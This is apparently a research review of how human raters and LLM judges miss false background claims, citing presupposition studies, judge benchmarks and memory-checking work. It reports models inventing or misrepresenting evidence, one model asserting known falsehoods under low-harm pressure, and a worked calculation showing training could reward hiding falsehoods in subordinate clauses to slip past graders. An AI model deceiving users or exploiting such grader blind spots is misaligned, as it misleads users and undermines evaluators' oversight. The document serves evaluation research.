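That counts against the idea that background falsehoods usually escape notice, but other answers may have alerted the evaluators. DeepSeek and Gemini had answered the same question by stating that the charter did not exist, so anyone who read those answers first already knew. Gemini then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The analysts considered this misleading speculation, but no evaluator reported it.

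Another question was about a non-existent summit on AI and democracy in Brussels. Gemini described the summit's outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics, and not every evaluator noticed that the event was invented. All of them noticed the error when ChatGPT treated the summit as real. Gemini's sources may have made its answer more convincing, or the evaluators may have read ChatGPT's answer after LeChat's, which denied that the summit existed.

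The evaluators did not explain why they missed errors, but the analysts inferred from their scores and comments that they had relied on length, fluency and the number of references. For example, one evaluator called an answer too brief to be fully justified, although the analysts thought it clear and complete.

In the second round, evaluators gave top marks to a LeChat answer about refunds for a delayed bus. The answer relied on rules for air travel and gave the wrong telephone number for the bus company, and nobody mentioned either problem. The telephone number is a side detail that a rater could catch only by looking it up. But the evaluators were scoring answers in that round, not listing errors, so they may have noticed a problem without reporting it.

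These cases are useful as examples, but they can't show how common such misses are. There were only three evaluators, all from the same research team as the analysts, and the analysts used their own judgement to decide what counted as an error.

### Failures that users do not mention

Chatbot users also judge answers, even when nobody asks them for a grade. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied about 27,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. They used language models to label, from the transcripts alone, how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, whether the conversation contained a failure, and whether the failure was visible in the conversation.

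Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible when the user gives no clear sign that something has gone wrong. After they set aside two large groups of unusual conversations, 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users and 22.1% among the most skilled. The skill labels describe how a user behaved in one conversation, not how long they had used AI.

The gap looks smaller when measured across all conversations. The most skilled users attempted harder tasks, and 64% of their conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. Multiplying these rates by the share of failures that were invisible gives about 14 invisible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 21 for the least skilled.

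The way the models labelled skill probably explains part of the remaining gap. They counted refining an answer over several turns as a sign of skill and accepting answers passively as a sign of lacking it. A user who objects to an error is therefore more likely to be labelled skilled, and the objection also makes the failure visible. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visible failures after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but those controls do not remove the overlap between the definitions of skill and visible failure.

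Some users may also have noticed an invisible failure, such as a false claim, and closed the window without saying so. Many of the failures were not false claims, since the category includes answers that drifted off topic or addressed the wrong question. The study shows that a user's silence is weak evidence that an answer was good, but it provides little evidence of how often people overlook false statements.

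### A small reward for putting a falsehood in the background

In Baker and Wagner's reading experiment, students who searched short paragraphs for false facts caught 80% of those in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. If raters did the same and took one point off for each falsehood they noticed, the expected penalty would be 0.80 points for a falsehood in a main clause and 0.69 for one in a subordinate clause. Training would then slightly favour putting falsehoods in subordinate clauses.

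If one point equals one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference of 0.11 means raters would prefer the version with the subordinate clause about 52.7% of the time. Removing the falsehood would gain either 0.69 or 0.80 points, so a model that can detect a false claim would raise its score much more by omitting the claim than by moving it into a subordinate clause.

Moving a claim from a main clause to a subordinate clause matters more when the model cannot detect whether the claim is false, or when raters like the extra detail. Suppose an impressive but false detail earns 0.75 points for making the answer seem well informed. Including it lowers the answer's score by 0.05 points on average if it is in a main clause, but raises the score by 0.06 if it is in a subordinate clause.

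The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Raters of AI answers detect errors at the same rates as Baker and Wagner's students. The rater studies suggest that they often catch fewer, and the gap between clauses could be larger or smaller.
- A noticed falsehood costs the same in either position. If raters forgive errors in side remarks, the incentive to put them there is stronger.
- Raters are equally happy with a true claim in either position, and equally likely to reject it by mistake.
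- The model produces both versions during training, and the reward model learns the small difference between them.

If 5% of a model's claims are false and the model cannot distinguish them from true ones, moving a claim into a subordinate clause gains only 0.0055 points on average. Raters who preferred direct wording by slightly more than that would reverse the incentive to state claims as background. A penalty of 1.16 points for falsehoods in subordinate clauses would also cancel the incentive, as would a claim checklist that made raters equally likely to catch errors in main and subordinate clauses.

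More raters help only if developers combine their verdicts well. With three raters who miss errors independently, a majority would catch about 90% of falsehoods in main clauses and 77% in subordinate ones, so the gap would grow to 12 points. If one rater's objection were enough to reject a claim, the rates would be 99% and 97%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because some errors fool most people. Counting every objection would also penalise more true claims.

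## Language models answering and judging false presuppositions

LLM judges now do much of the grading that people used to do, so it matters whether they also overlook false background claims. Researchers know far more about how models answer questions than about how they grade answers. In a typical experiment, a user assumes something false, and the model either corrects the assumption or answers as if it were true. A model that grades someone else's answer does not have to contradict the user, so models may fail less often at grading than these experiments suggest.

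### An early test with trivia questions

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT on Moses-type questions from Hannon and Daneman's 2001 experiment. One question asked about a comic strip in which Snoopy is "a black and white cat" (he is a dog). A second version called him a mouse, which is less close in meaning to "dog", and a third correctly called him a dog. They told the model to answer the question or, if it contained an error, to reply "wrong". They asked each question 1,000 times.

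ChatGPT reported an error 13% of the time for close impostors, 17% for distant ones and almost never for sound questions. Vicuna, a smaller open model, reported about 2% of each kind of error. Hannon and Daneman's human participants had caught between 53% and 68% of the errors.

Cai and colleagues describe ChatGPT's pattern as humanlike because it missed more errors when the wrong word was close to the right one. But the difference was only 4 percentage points, and it was no longer significant once they removed questions that earlier papers had printed as examples, which the model might have seen in training. The low detection rate is the clearer result, but it is hard to interpret because the experiment did not separately test ChatGPT's knowledge. Some of the misses may have come from a lack of knowledge, for instance about Snoopy.

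Other researchers were building larger collections of faulty questions at about the same time. One of the best known is CREPE, a 2023 dataset that tests whether systems can answer open-ended questions containing false presuppositions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) reports that even models trained specifically for this task had difficulty identifying and refuting such presuppositions.

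### Plausible falsehoods and blatant ones

The most systematic work on wording is Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. They wrote 1,104 German prompts, each about a politician at a rival party's conference. One was a question about whether the audience possibly applauded when Janine Wissler, of the Left party, stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. The prompts used 23 presupposition triggers in questions, negated sentences and sentences with words such as "possibly". Half involved something likely at a conference, such as a speech, and half something unlikely, such as karaoke.

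Three models answered every prompt three times, and annotators decided whether each answer accepted the false presupposition, rejected it or left the matter unclear. Mistral-7B rejected the presupposition in only 2.4% of its answers.

| Prompts | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.1% | 15.6% |
| Likely activity | 73.7% | 11.4% |
| Unlikely activity | 94.3% | 19.7% |
| Plain question | 84.5% | 20.5% |
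| With negation | 84.9% | 16.3% |
| With "possibly" or similar | 82.8% | 9.4% |

The likelihood of the activity was the only factor that strongly affected both models. Placing the falsehood under a negation or "possibly" affected Llama but not GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted the falsehood most often after verbs such as "regret" (13.8%) and least often with quantifiers (4.2%), but in the full statistical analysis the choice of trigger had no significant effect of its own on whether either model accepted or rejected a falsehood.

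GPT-4o may have rejected fewer of the likely stories because it had weaker grounds for doing so. A party leader could conceivably give a guest speech at a rival's conference, and no model can be certain that this never happened. The result resembles the survivors problem, in which people miss a wrong word that suits the scene, but this explanation is simpler. GPT-4o also rejected more of the stories that paired the AfD with the Left (91.4%) than of those that paired the Left with the centre-left SPD (69.7%), whose politicians might more plausibly visit each other.

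Every prompt contained a falsehood, so the experiment can't reveal false alarms.

### Patients' questions and the price of suspicion

False alarms are a serious problem in medicine. In *Cancer-Myth*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Zhu, Chen and colleagues first had three cancer physicians assess models' answers to questions from real patients. The answers were generally accurate but often left a false presupposition uncorrected. The researchers then assembled 585 expert-verified cancer questions with false presuppositions, chosen to be difficult for models.

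None of the tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of the false presuppositions. The questions were chosen to trip models up, so this figure is probably lower than it would be for ordinary patients' questions.

Zhu and colleagues raised the rate to 80% by adding cautionary instructions, which they refined with an automatic method. With these instructions, the model also objected to non-existent false presuppositions 41% of the time on 150 questions that physicians had confirmed were sound. Scores on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

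Those rates would be a problem in practice. If one question in ten contained a false presupposition, then out of 100 questions the model would correct 8 of the 10 faulty ones but wrongly object to about 37 of the 90 sound ones. Kamas and colleagues found a milder version of this in people, who rejected more sound questions when capital letters drew attention to a name. An LLM judge told to look for false background claims could easily start objecting to sound ones too, and anyone who measured only its detection rate would consider it a success.

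### What extra reasoning changes

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which should help if the problem is hasty reading. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests expressing increasing belief in it. In the Curie example, the mildest request would be "Did Marie Curie win two Nobel Prizes in physics?" The strongest would be a demand for an article, with citations, about how she won them.

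The table gives the share of responses that disagreed with false claims and agreed with true ones, averaged over all five kinds of request. For GPT-5 Mini, it compares minimal and medium reasoning.

| Model | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
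| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning improved every model's performance on false claims, by 1.6 to 13 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of these claims. The results for true claims help show whether a model's judgement improved or it just disagreed more often. GPT-OSS improved on both kinds of claim. Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones, so it had partly just become more likely to disagree.

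The averages include neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, so some of the failures are ordinary factual errors. Models agreed more often as the requests expressed more belief, which shows the effect of presupposition. With the strongest requests, the reasoning models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims. But those requests also asked for a one-sided article instead of an answer to a question, so a model could have recognized that a claim was false and still argued for it.

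Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the models' reasoning. In 57% of cases, the model expressed some uncertainty in its reasoning. In most of those cases, it then introduced a small factual error while collecting evidence for the claim and built on that error until the conclusion looked well supported. In 43% of all cases, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it, either in its reasoning or in its response. It invented evidence in about 12% of all cases, almost always when the user had asked for an article.

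Models also gave fewer neutral responses when they reasoned, and Sathyanathan and colleagues found these responses more confident and persuasive overall. That could make the remaining errors harder for graders to notice, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked the fewest errors in the most assertive answers.

### Newer models

Some models from 2026 do considerably better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test of false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that part of the card, Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic made the test harder than in previous cards, so these figures can't be compared with earlier ones.

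Results are similar on BullshitBench, a public test of whether models challenge nonsense. Its second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, all based on premises that make no sense. Arena, a site that compares models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series scored far above the rest of the more than 80 models tested. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Late that year, Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time.

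That is real progress, and the gap between companies suggests that training choices matter as well as general ability. However, a nonsensical premise is like putting Nixon on the Ark, which is easier to notice than putting Moses there. Plausible claims are the most likely to get past a grader, and none of the studies described here reports results for the newer Claude models on Cancer-Myth or the German prompts.

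Honesty also does not necessarily improve with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model released that September, has no separate section on false premises, but it reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knows to be false, Mythos 5.1 complies more often if it judges the harm to be low.

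### Judging whether an answer rejected the falsehood

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, come closest to testing graders. They reused the answers about party conferences and those from Lachenmaier and colleagues' study of what German parties stand for, all of which human annotators had already labelled. They gave the LLM judge the user's question, a model's answer and a statement of the false presupposition, and had it label the answer as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or unclear.

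The table shows how often each model rejected the falsehood when answering, and how often its label matched the human one when judging. The last column is the score a judge would get by always choosing the label annotators most often gave that model's answers. This score is calculated from the two original studies and assumes that each model judged a typical sample of its own answers.

| Questions | Model | Rejected the falsehood when answering | Judged correctly | Always the commonest label |
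|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party conferences | Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% | 92% |
| Party conferences | Llama-3-8B | 16% | 44% | 50% |
| Party conferences | GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Party positions | Mistral-7B | 10% | 38% | 64% |
| Party positions | Llama-3-8B | 21% | 43% | 48% |
| Party positions | GPT-4o | 38% | 63% | 41% |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are better at judging than at answering. Mistral's rise from 2% to 33% may not support this, because picking one of the three labels at random would also be right about 33% of the time. Annotators labelled 92% of Mistral's answers about conferences as accepting the falsehood, so always choosing "accepts" would have been far more accurate than Mistral was. The small models were poor at both answering and judging. Only GPT-4o, on the questions about party positions, was clearly more accurate than always choosing the most common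 label.

GPT-4o's results also seem to show that answering and judging abilities are correlated. On the conference questions, when GPT-4o judged an item correctly, it had also rejected the falsehood in its own answer 97.1% of the time. When it judged an item wrongly, it had done so 3.0% of the time. For party positions, the figures were 60.9% and 4.9%. One explanation is that GPT-4o spotted certain falsehoods in both roles and missed others in both.

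However, a bias in judging could produce the same pattern. A judge that labeled every answer as rejecting the falsehood would be right about every answer that did reject it and wrong about every answer that did not. Its two figures would be 100% and 0%, even though it had no ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

The published figures suggest that GPT-4o leaned this way. If it judged its own answers, it mislabelled about 9 in 10 of the conference answers that failed to reject the falsehood, and about 6 in 10 of those about party positions, but at most about 5% of the answers that did reject it. Some of the mistakes may have been mix-ups between "accepts" and "unclear", which the figures do not separate. Any others would be the kind that matters most in training, because the judge would have labelled answers as rejecting the falsehood when they did not.

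GPT-4o made these errors even though Sieker and Zarrieß told it exactly which presupposition was false. It only had to compare the answer with that statement, while an ordinary grader has to notice that an answer takes something for granted, suspect that it might be false, and check it. This task was easier than real grading, where LLM judges often lack even a reference answer, so a high score would have been little evidence that they catch false background claims.

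The weak results may not hold for current models. Sathyanathan and colleagues also used an LLM judge, which received the claim and labeled each response as agreeing with it, disagreeing or neutral. Measured against the majority view of three human annotators on 397 responses, the judge had an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false flags, and 1 is perfect.) So at least one LLM judge could reliably identify an answer's stance on a claim when given the claim. The judges on BullshitBench were three stronger models, and they agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

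Sieker and Zarrieß did test newer models on a related skill, choosing between "the" and "a" (or "both" and "all"). People normally say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because everyone knows there is only one. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always picked the right word when completing a sentence, but they correctly judged only 86% and 82% of finished sentences. M-Prometheus, a model built for judging, got 80% right, while the general-purpose GPT-4.1 got 99%. None of these sentences contained a falsehood, but the results suggest that a model that writes well, or is sold as a judge, may not judge presuppositions well.

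### Which part of a sentence a model replies to

A model could overlook background claims because its replies favour the main point. Kim and Misra found this preference in ten small open models, using sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" They split each sentence into two statements, here that the librarian likes pasta and that the librarian is famous, and had each model write replies to both separately. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to each reply as a response to the full sentence.

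Kim and Misra divided the logarithm of each reply's probability by its number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so that long replies would not score lower just for being long. They kept ten replies to each statement, which gave 100 pairs, and counted how often the reply to the main clause scored higher.

A model might favour the main clause only because it comes last. Kim and Misra tested this by repeating the procedure with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both statements are part of the main point. The preference for the second statement was stronger in the "who" sentences than in the "and" sentences, so position does not fully explain it. The preference was also stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the versions without that training.

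Kim and Misra then started the replies with "Hey, wait a minute", a phrase that helps people object to background content. This weakened the models' preference for responding to the main clause but did not reverse it. People are more willing than the models to use the phrase to respond to the side remark.

The result shows that models are sensitive to the difference between main point and background. They would need this sensitivity to check background less, but the result doesn't show that they check it less. A person who reads about the famous librarian will also usually reply about the fame, but may still know that the librarian hates pasta. Researchers could test detection by making one of the two statements false, asking a model to find any errors, and comparing how often it finds them in each position, as Baker and Wagner did with students. Kim and Misra's largest models had about 8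 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the test would be worth running on models that developers use as judges.

### Do models process background shallowly?

Researchers have started to borrow the psychologists' vocabulary. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic illusion in a model as a confident wrong answer that becomes correct when someone rephrases the question, changes the instructions or adjusts the randomness of the output, without giving any hints. The paper calls the error a confabulation if no variation produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt. About ten rephrasings are usually enough for a stable label.

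The definition is useful because it builds a knowledge check into the test, but it is much broader than the Moses illusion. It covers any mistake that rephrasing can fix, whether or not the question contained a false word. It also sets a low bar for knowledge, since one correct answer among all the rephrasings is enough. In the median case, the two models studied were right on only 17% and 13% of the rephrasings. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, particularly where only a few answers were plausible.

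Attributing an error to shallow processing is a stronger claim, because it is a claim about how the error arose. To show this in a model, one would have to rule out at least three other causes.

The best evidence on whether models accept falsehoods because they lack knowledge comes from Lachenmaier and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o's knowledge with direct questions. They also asked it loaded questions, which took a false party position for granted. GPT-4o accepted the falsehood in 41% of its answers to the loaded questions and rejected it in 38%, and the rest were unclear. Where its direct answers were nearly all wrong, it accepted the falsehood all three times for 85% of the loaded questions, and ignorance clearly explains those cases. But where it had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the falsehood all three times for only 53% of the loaded questions, so something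 besides ignorance must account for many of the remaining failures.

**Deference to the user.** Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models imitate the human reluctance to embarrass people. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" and 63.6% when it was "no". This shows a preference for agreement, but the cause may be a general habit of saying yes, because a user who asks "Is it true that...?" does not reveal what they believe. The trend in Sathyanathan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of deference, because the user's apparent belief in the claims grew while the claims stayed the same. However, the strongest requests also asked for a different kind of text.

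**Cooperative answering.** A model may identify the error and still answer the question the user probably meant, much as Reder and Kusbit's participants did when told to ignore small errors. If so, clear instructions to report errors should solve the problem. They did not for ChatGPT in 2023, which reported at most 17% of the errors when Cai and colleagues asked for them. On the cancer questions, however, a cautionary prompt raised detection to 80%. Such a prompt probably adds little medical knowledge, so the models must already have had much of what they needed. But the false-alarm rate was 41%, so part of the increase came from flagging questions indiscriminately.

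None of these results separates failing to notice a falsehood from other causes of failure. Failing models often express uncertainty in their written reasoning, which suggests that they had not simply missed the falsehood. But a model can write "I'm not sure" about a claim without having identified what is wrong with it, and written reasoning does not necessarily reflect the computation that produced the answer.

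Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested ten models that had learned Dutch, using incoherent passages that people tend to read as coherent. The models showed signs of the same illusion, but simple classifiers trained on their internal activity could detect information about whether a passage was coherent. A model can apparently represent a problem internally without its output reflecting it, which is closer to failing to use information than to failing to take it in. The study tested coherence, and the evidence reviewed here includes no comparable test for false background claims.

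The comparison with human reading is also loose. A standard language model runs every word through the same number of processing steps, so it can't skim a clause as a tired reader might. But it can give a word little weight when predicting the next one, which might have a similar effect. If haste were the main cause, longer reasoning should fix most of the errors, but it fixed only a modest part of them in Sathyanathan and colleagues' experiment.

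On present evidence, "shallow processing" is a reasonable guess about the cause of some model errors, but the term shouldn't be applied to all of them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists the Moses illusion among human biases with clear parallels in language models, and cautions against concluding from isolated failures that a model lacks an ability. Similar errors in humans and models also don't prove a similar cause.

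The causes would carry over from answering to grading to different degrees. An LLM judge that lacks a fact when it answers will also lack it when it grades. Deference to the user should matter less when the falsehood comes from another model's answer and the user's question is sound, although the judge might defer to a confident answer instead. Cooperative answering should be less of a problem if the grading instructions say that every false statement counts.

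An inexpensive experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could put the same false claim about Curie's second prize in a user's question and in two answers for the model to grade, one stating it as background and the other as the main point. They would also ask the model about the claim directly to check whether it knows the fact, and include matching true claims to count false alarms. If a model that knows the fact accepts the falsehood in the user's question but catches it as background in an answer, the cause is probably deference to the user. If it misses the falsehood in both places but catches it as the main point of an answer, it is missing the error because the error is stated as background.

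## LLM judges grading wrong answers: missing references and shared errors

An LLM judge often passes a wrong answer because it can't answer the question correctly itself. Giving the judge a reference answer helps a lot in grading the main point, but the reference usually doesn't cover claims the answer makes in passing. Adding more judges helps less than you might expect, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

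### Grading without a reference answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether models can grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 hard questions about business and finance, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six language models answered every question. Annotators judged each answer three times and were told to reject it if any part was wrong, so an error in a side remark was enough to fail an answer.

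Five of the models then graded the answers. Krumdick and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Without a correct reference, the models agreed closely with the annotators only on questions the models had answered correctly themselves. In one test, GPT-4o had to choose between a right and a wrong response, using its own answer as the reference. On questions it had answered wrong, its kappa was 0.16, presumably because it often preferred the response that shared its mistake.

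References written by experts removed most of the difficulty. With them, a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o did without them. They also helped on questions the judge had answered correctly. This suggests that a model, roughly like people in the Moses illusion, does not always use information it has learned when it grades, although some of the models' correct answers may have been lucky.

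References also need checking. GPT-4 wrote the references supplied with the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and 15 were wrong or badly reasoned. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

The judges in that study date from 2024, but newer work has similar findings. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in experiments in three languages that judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. In a sample that people also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts. The 85% is an extreme, not an estimate of how often a typical judge is wrong. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge with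 references on a sample of answers before relying on it without them.

Judges that rate answers on a scale are similarly lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that scores bunched near the top, because most answers look good in isolation.

Stronger judges need reference answers less. In JudgeBench, a common test of judges, the judge picks which of two answers is objectively correct, so guessing scores about 50%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that GPT-4o chose correctly 66.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested small judges, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on questions about solar-cell materials. Without the answer key, they could not reliably tell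 right answers from wrong ones. Even with it, the smaller one accepted 17% of the wrong answers.

### References that conflict with the judge's own answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts what they have learned. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges had to grade by the reference, so they were supposed to accept an answer naming John and reject one naming Buffon.

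On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones, about what guessing would give. The drop was largest for answers that matched the false reference, because judges often rejected those answers. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions, while a version that reasons before answering lost 13.8.

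These judges may not have done any harm. Refusing to accept "Joyce John II" breaks the instructions, but a developer might want to know that a reference is absurd. For grading, it is more worrying when the reference is correct and the judge is mistaken.

Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and compared its grading under the correct reference with its grading under a reference that repeated its mistake. Accuracy was nearly identical. They take this as a sign that judges grade well when the reference agrees with their beliefs, but the judges apparently followed the correct references about as well, even though these contradicted their answers. Models may be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a correct reference easily overrides them. On this evidence, conflicts between a judge's beliefs and the reference are mainly a problem when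 the reference is wrong or the facts have changed since the judge's training.

### What a reference answer leaves out

In the Curie example, a typical reference would be one line saying that her notebooks are still radioactive. An answer that agrees but also mentions "her second Nobel Prize in physics" would match that line, and the reference wouldn't help the judge check the claim about the prize.

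Some grading instructions also direct the judge away from side claims. In *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual questions, the judge checks whether a response contains the meaning of the reference answer. Under the rubric in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the judge grades "central factual correctness". These rules are sensible for short factual questions.

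Grading against reference answers works well for an answer's main point. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), this method wrongly accepted only 5 of 624 answers. It wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references did not cover every acceptable answer.

A judge told to reject anything the reference does not mention would also reject true details. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge graded answers to Korean legal questions against official answers. It wrongly passed 0.9% of the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, mostly where the official answer was short and the model's was more specific. References also work poorly for tasks with many acceptable answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge called Kev-4B scored 88% on JudgeBench with references. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

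A source text covers much more than a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then told the user that the passages did not give enough information to determine it. A judge given only this answer found no errors in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them included a price range.

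Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on a larger collection of answers and summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success on faulty and sound items, so 0.5 is chance. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source text, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. On news articles, a judge given only a reference summary did no better than one given neither the summary nor the article. Adding the reference summary to the article cancelled 82% of the gain in precision from the article. A summary leaves out most of an article, so the judge may have objected to true sentences that the reference omitted.

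A developer checking an answer about Curie's notebooks this way would need a reference closer to a biography than a one-line answer. Even a reference that identified the exact falsehood might not be enough, since GPT-4o mislabelled many answers after Sieker and Zarrieß had told it which presupposition was false.

Judges also make mistakes about the main point of an answer. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of models' memory, includes a hand-sorted list of 96 errors that DeepSeek-R1 made as a judge. In 32 of them, it called a wrong answer correct or faulted it only for containing too much information. Its errors usually came from failing to identify the core of the answer. A study that counted only falsehoods missed in the background could therefore exaggerate the importance of those misses.

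### FACTWASH: when the core fact survives

The closest example of a judge checking the core of a text and missing the rest comes from research on AI memory. Many AI assistants store short notes about past conversations. In an example from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), an assistant is told that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores a note that Alice became an administrator on a particular date. The note omits that this was hearsay, and another program might use it to give Alice access she should not have.

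Kwon built a rule-based checker to catch such changes and compared it with LLM judges. Each judge saw the original text and the stored memory, and decided whether the memory would mislead a later reader. The main comparison used 44 real memories, 20 of which a human labeller had judged misleading by the same criterion.

| Checker | Misleading memories caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 24 |
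|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Rule-based checker | 19 | about 7 |

Haiku missed 14 of the 20, and the larger Sonnet missed half. In explaining its misses, the judge wrote that a memory "accurately captures the core fact" or preserved the key information. Kwon had asked whether the memory would mislead a reader, but the judge seems to have checked only whether the main claim was still there. It made this mistake even though it had the full original text, which most graders don't get.

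Haiku can detect when a memory leaves out that a claim was hearsay. It caught 24 of the 26 misleading memories in a second set, which Kwon wrote with unusual phrasing to defeat the rule-based checker. Kwon's explanation is that the judge catches the problem when the original contains an obvious marker such as "rumor has it", but passes memories that read plausibly. This is similar to the survivors problem.

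The results are only suggestive. Kwon tried one wording of the question on two models, and notes that a different prompt might do better. With only 20 misleading memories, Haiku's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The labels are also uncertain, because Kwon changed 12 of 40 when repeating the exercise on a related set of memories. Some of the misses may not involve lost hearsay, since 9 of 20 bad memories in conversations written to contain hearsay had other faults.

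The comparison with background claims is also loose. These memories lost the source of the main claim and the doubt about it, whereas a false background claim is a separate falsehood that the answer adds. A closer test would insert a false side remark into some memories and a false main claim into others, then compare how many of each the judge catches.

### Judges that repeat each other's mistakes

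A second judge is a useful safeguard only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this by comparing the mistakes of LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with those of Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers and gives probabilities but writes no text. Because Jev works so differently, it might make different errors.

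On HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to health questions that doctors have judged, the LLM judges repeated 55.8% of Jev's wrong verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were unrelated. The overlap was greater for the errors Jev was most confident about. On 12 such errors, three LLM judges repeated Jev's mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

When several judges disagree with the human label, the label may be wrong. This could explain some of the overlap on the other datasets, where most of Jev's confident errors were on items that the human raters had disagreed about. It is less likely to explain the overlap on HealthBench, because the doctors had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 items.

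To see why shared errors matter, suppose three judges each miss 20% of false background claims. Their misses could all be unrelated, or half of each judge's misses could be claims that fool all three, with the rest unrelated.

| | Unrelated misses | Half of the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| A second judge repeats the first one's miss | 20% | 56% |
| The majority misses the false claim | 10% | 13% |
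| All three judges miss it | 0.8% | 10% |

The 56% is close to the HealthBench figure, although that figure also includes cases where judges were too strict. Shared errors weaken a majority vote only modestly, but they do much more harm to a rule that rejects a claim whenever any judge objects. That rule would let through 10% of false claims instead of 0.8%, and adding more judges of the same kind could not bring the rate below 10%.

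In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, no combination of judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. But a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and without them, a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. Panels did better in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), where combining three judges that had reference answers raised their agreement with people to a kappa of 0.79.

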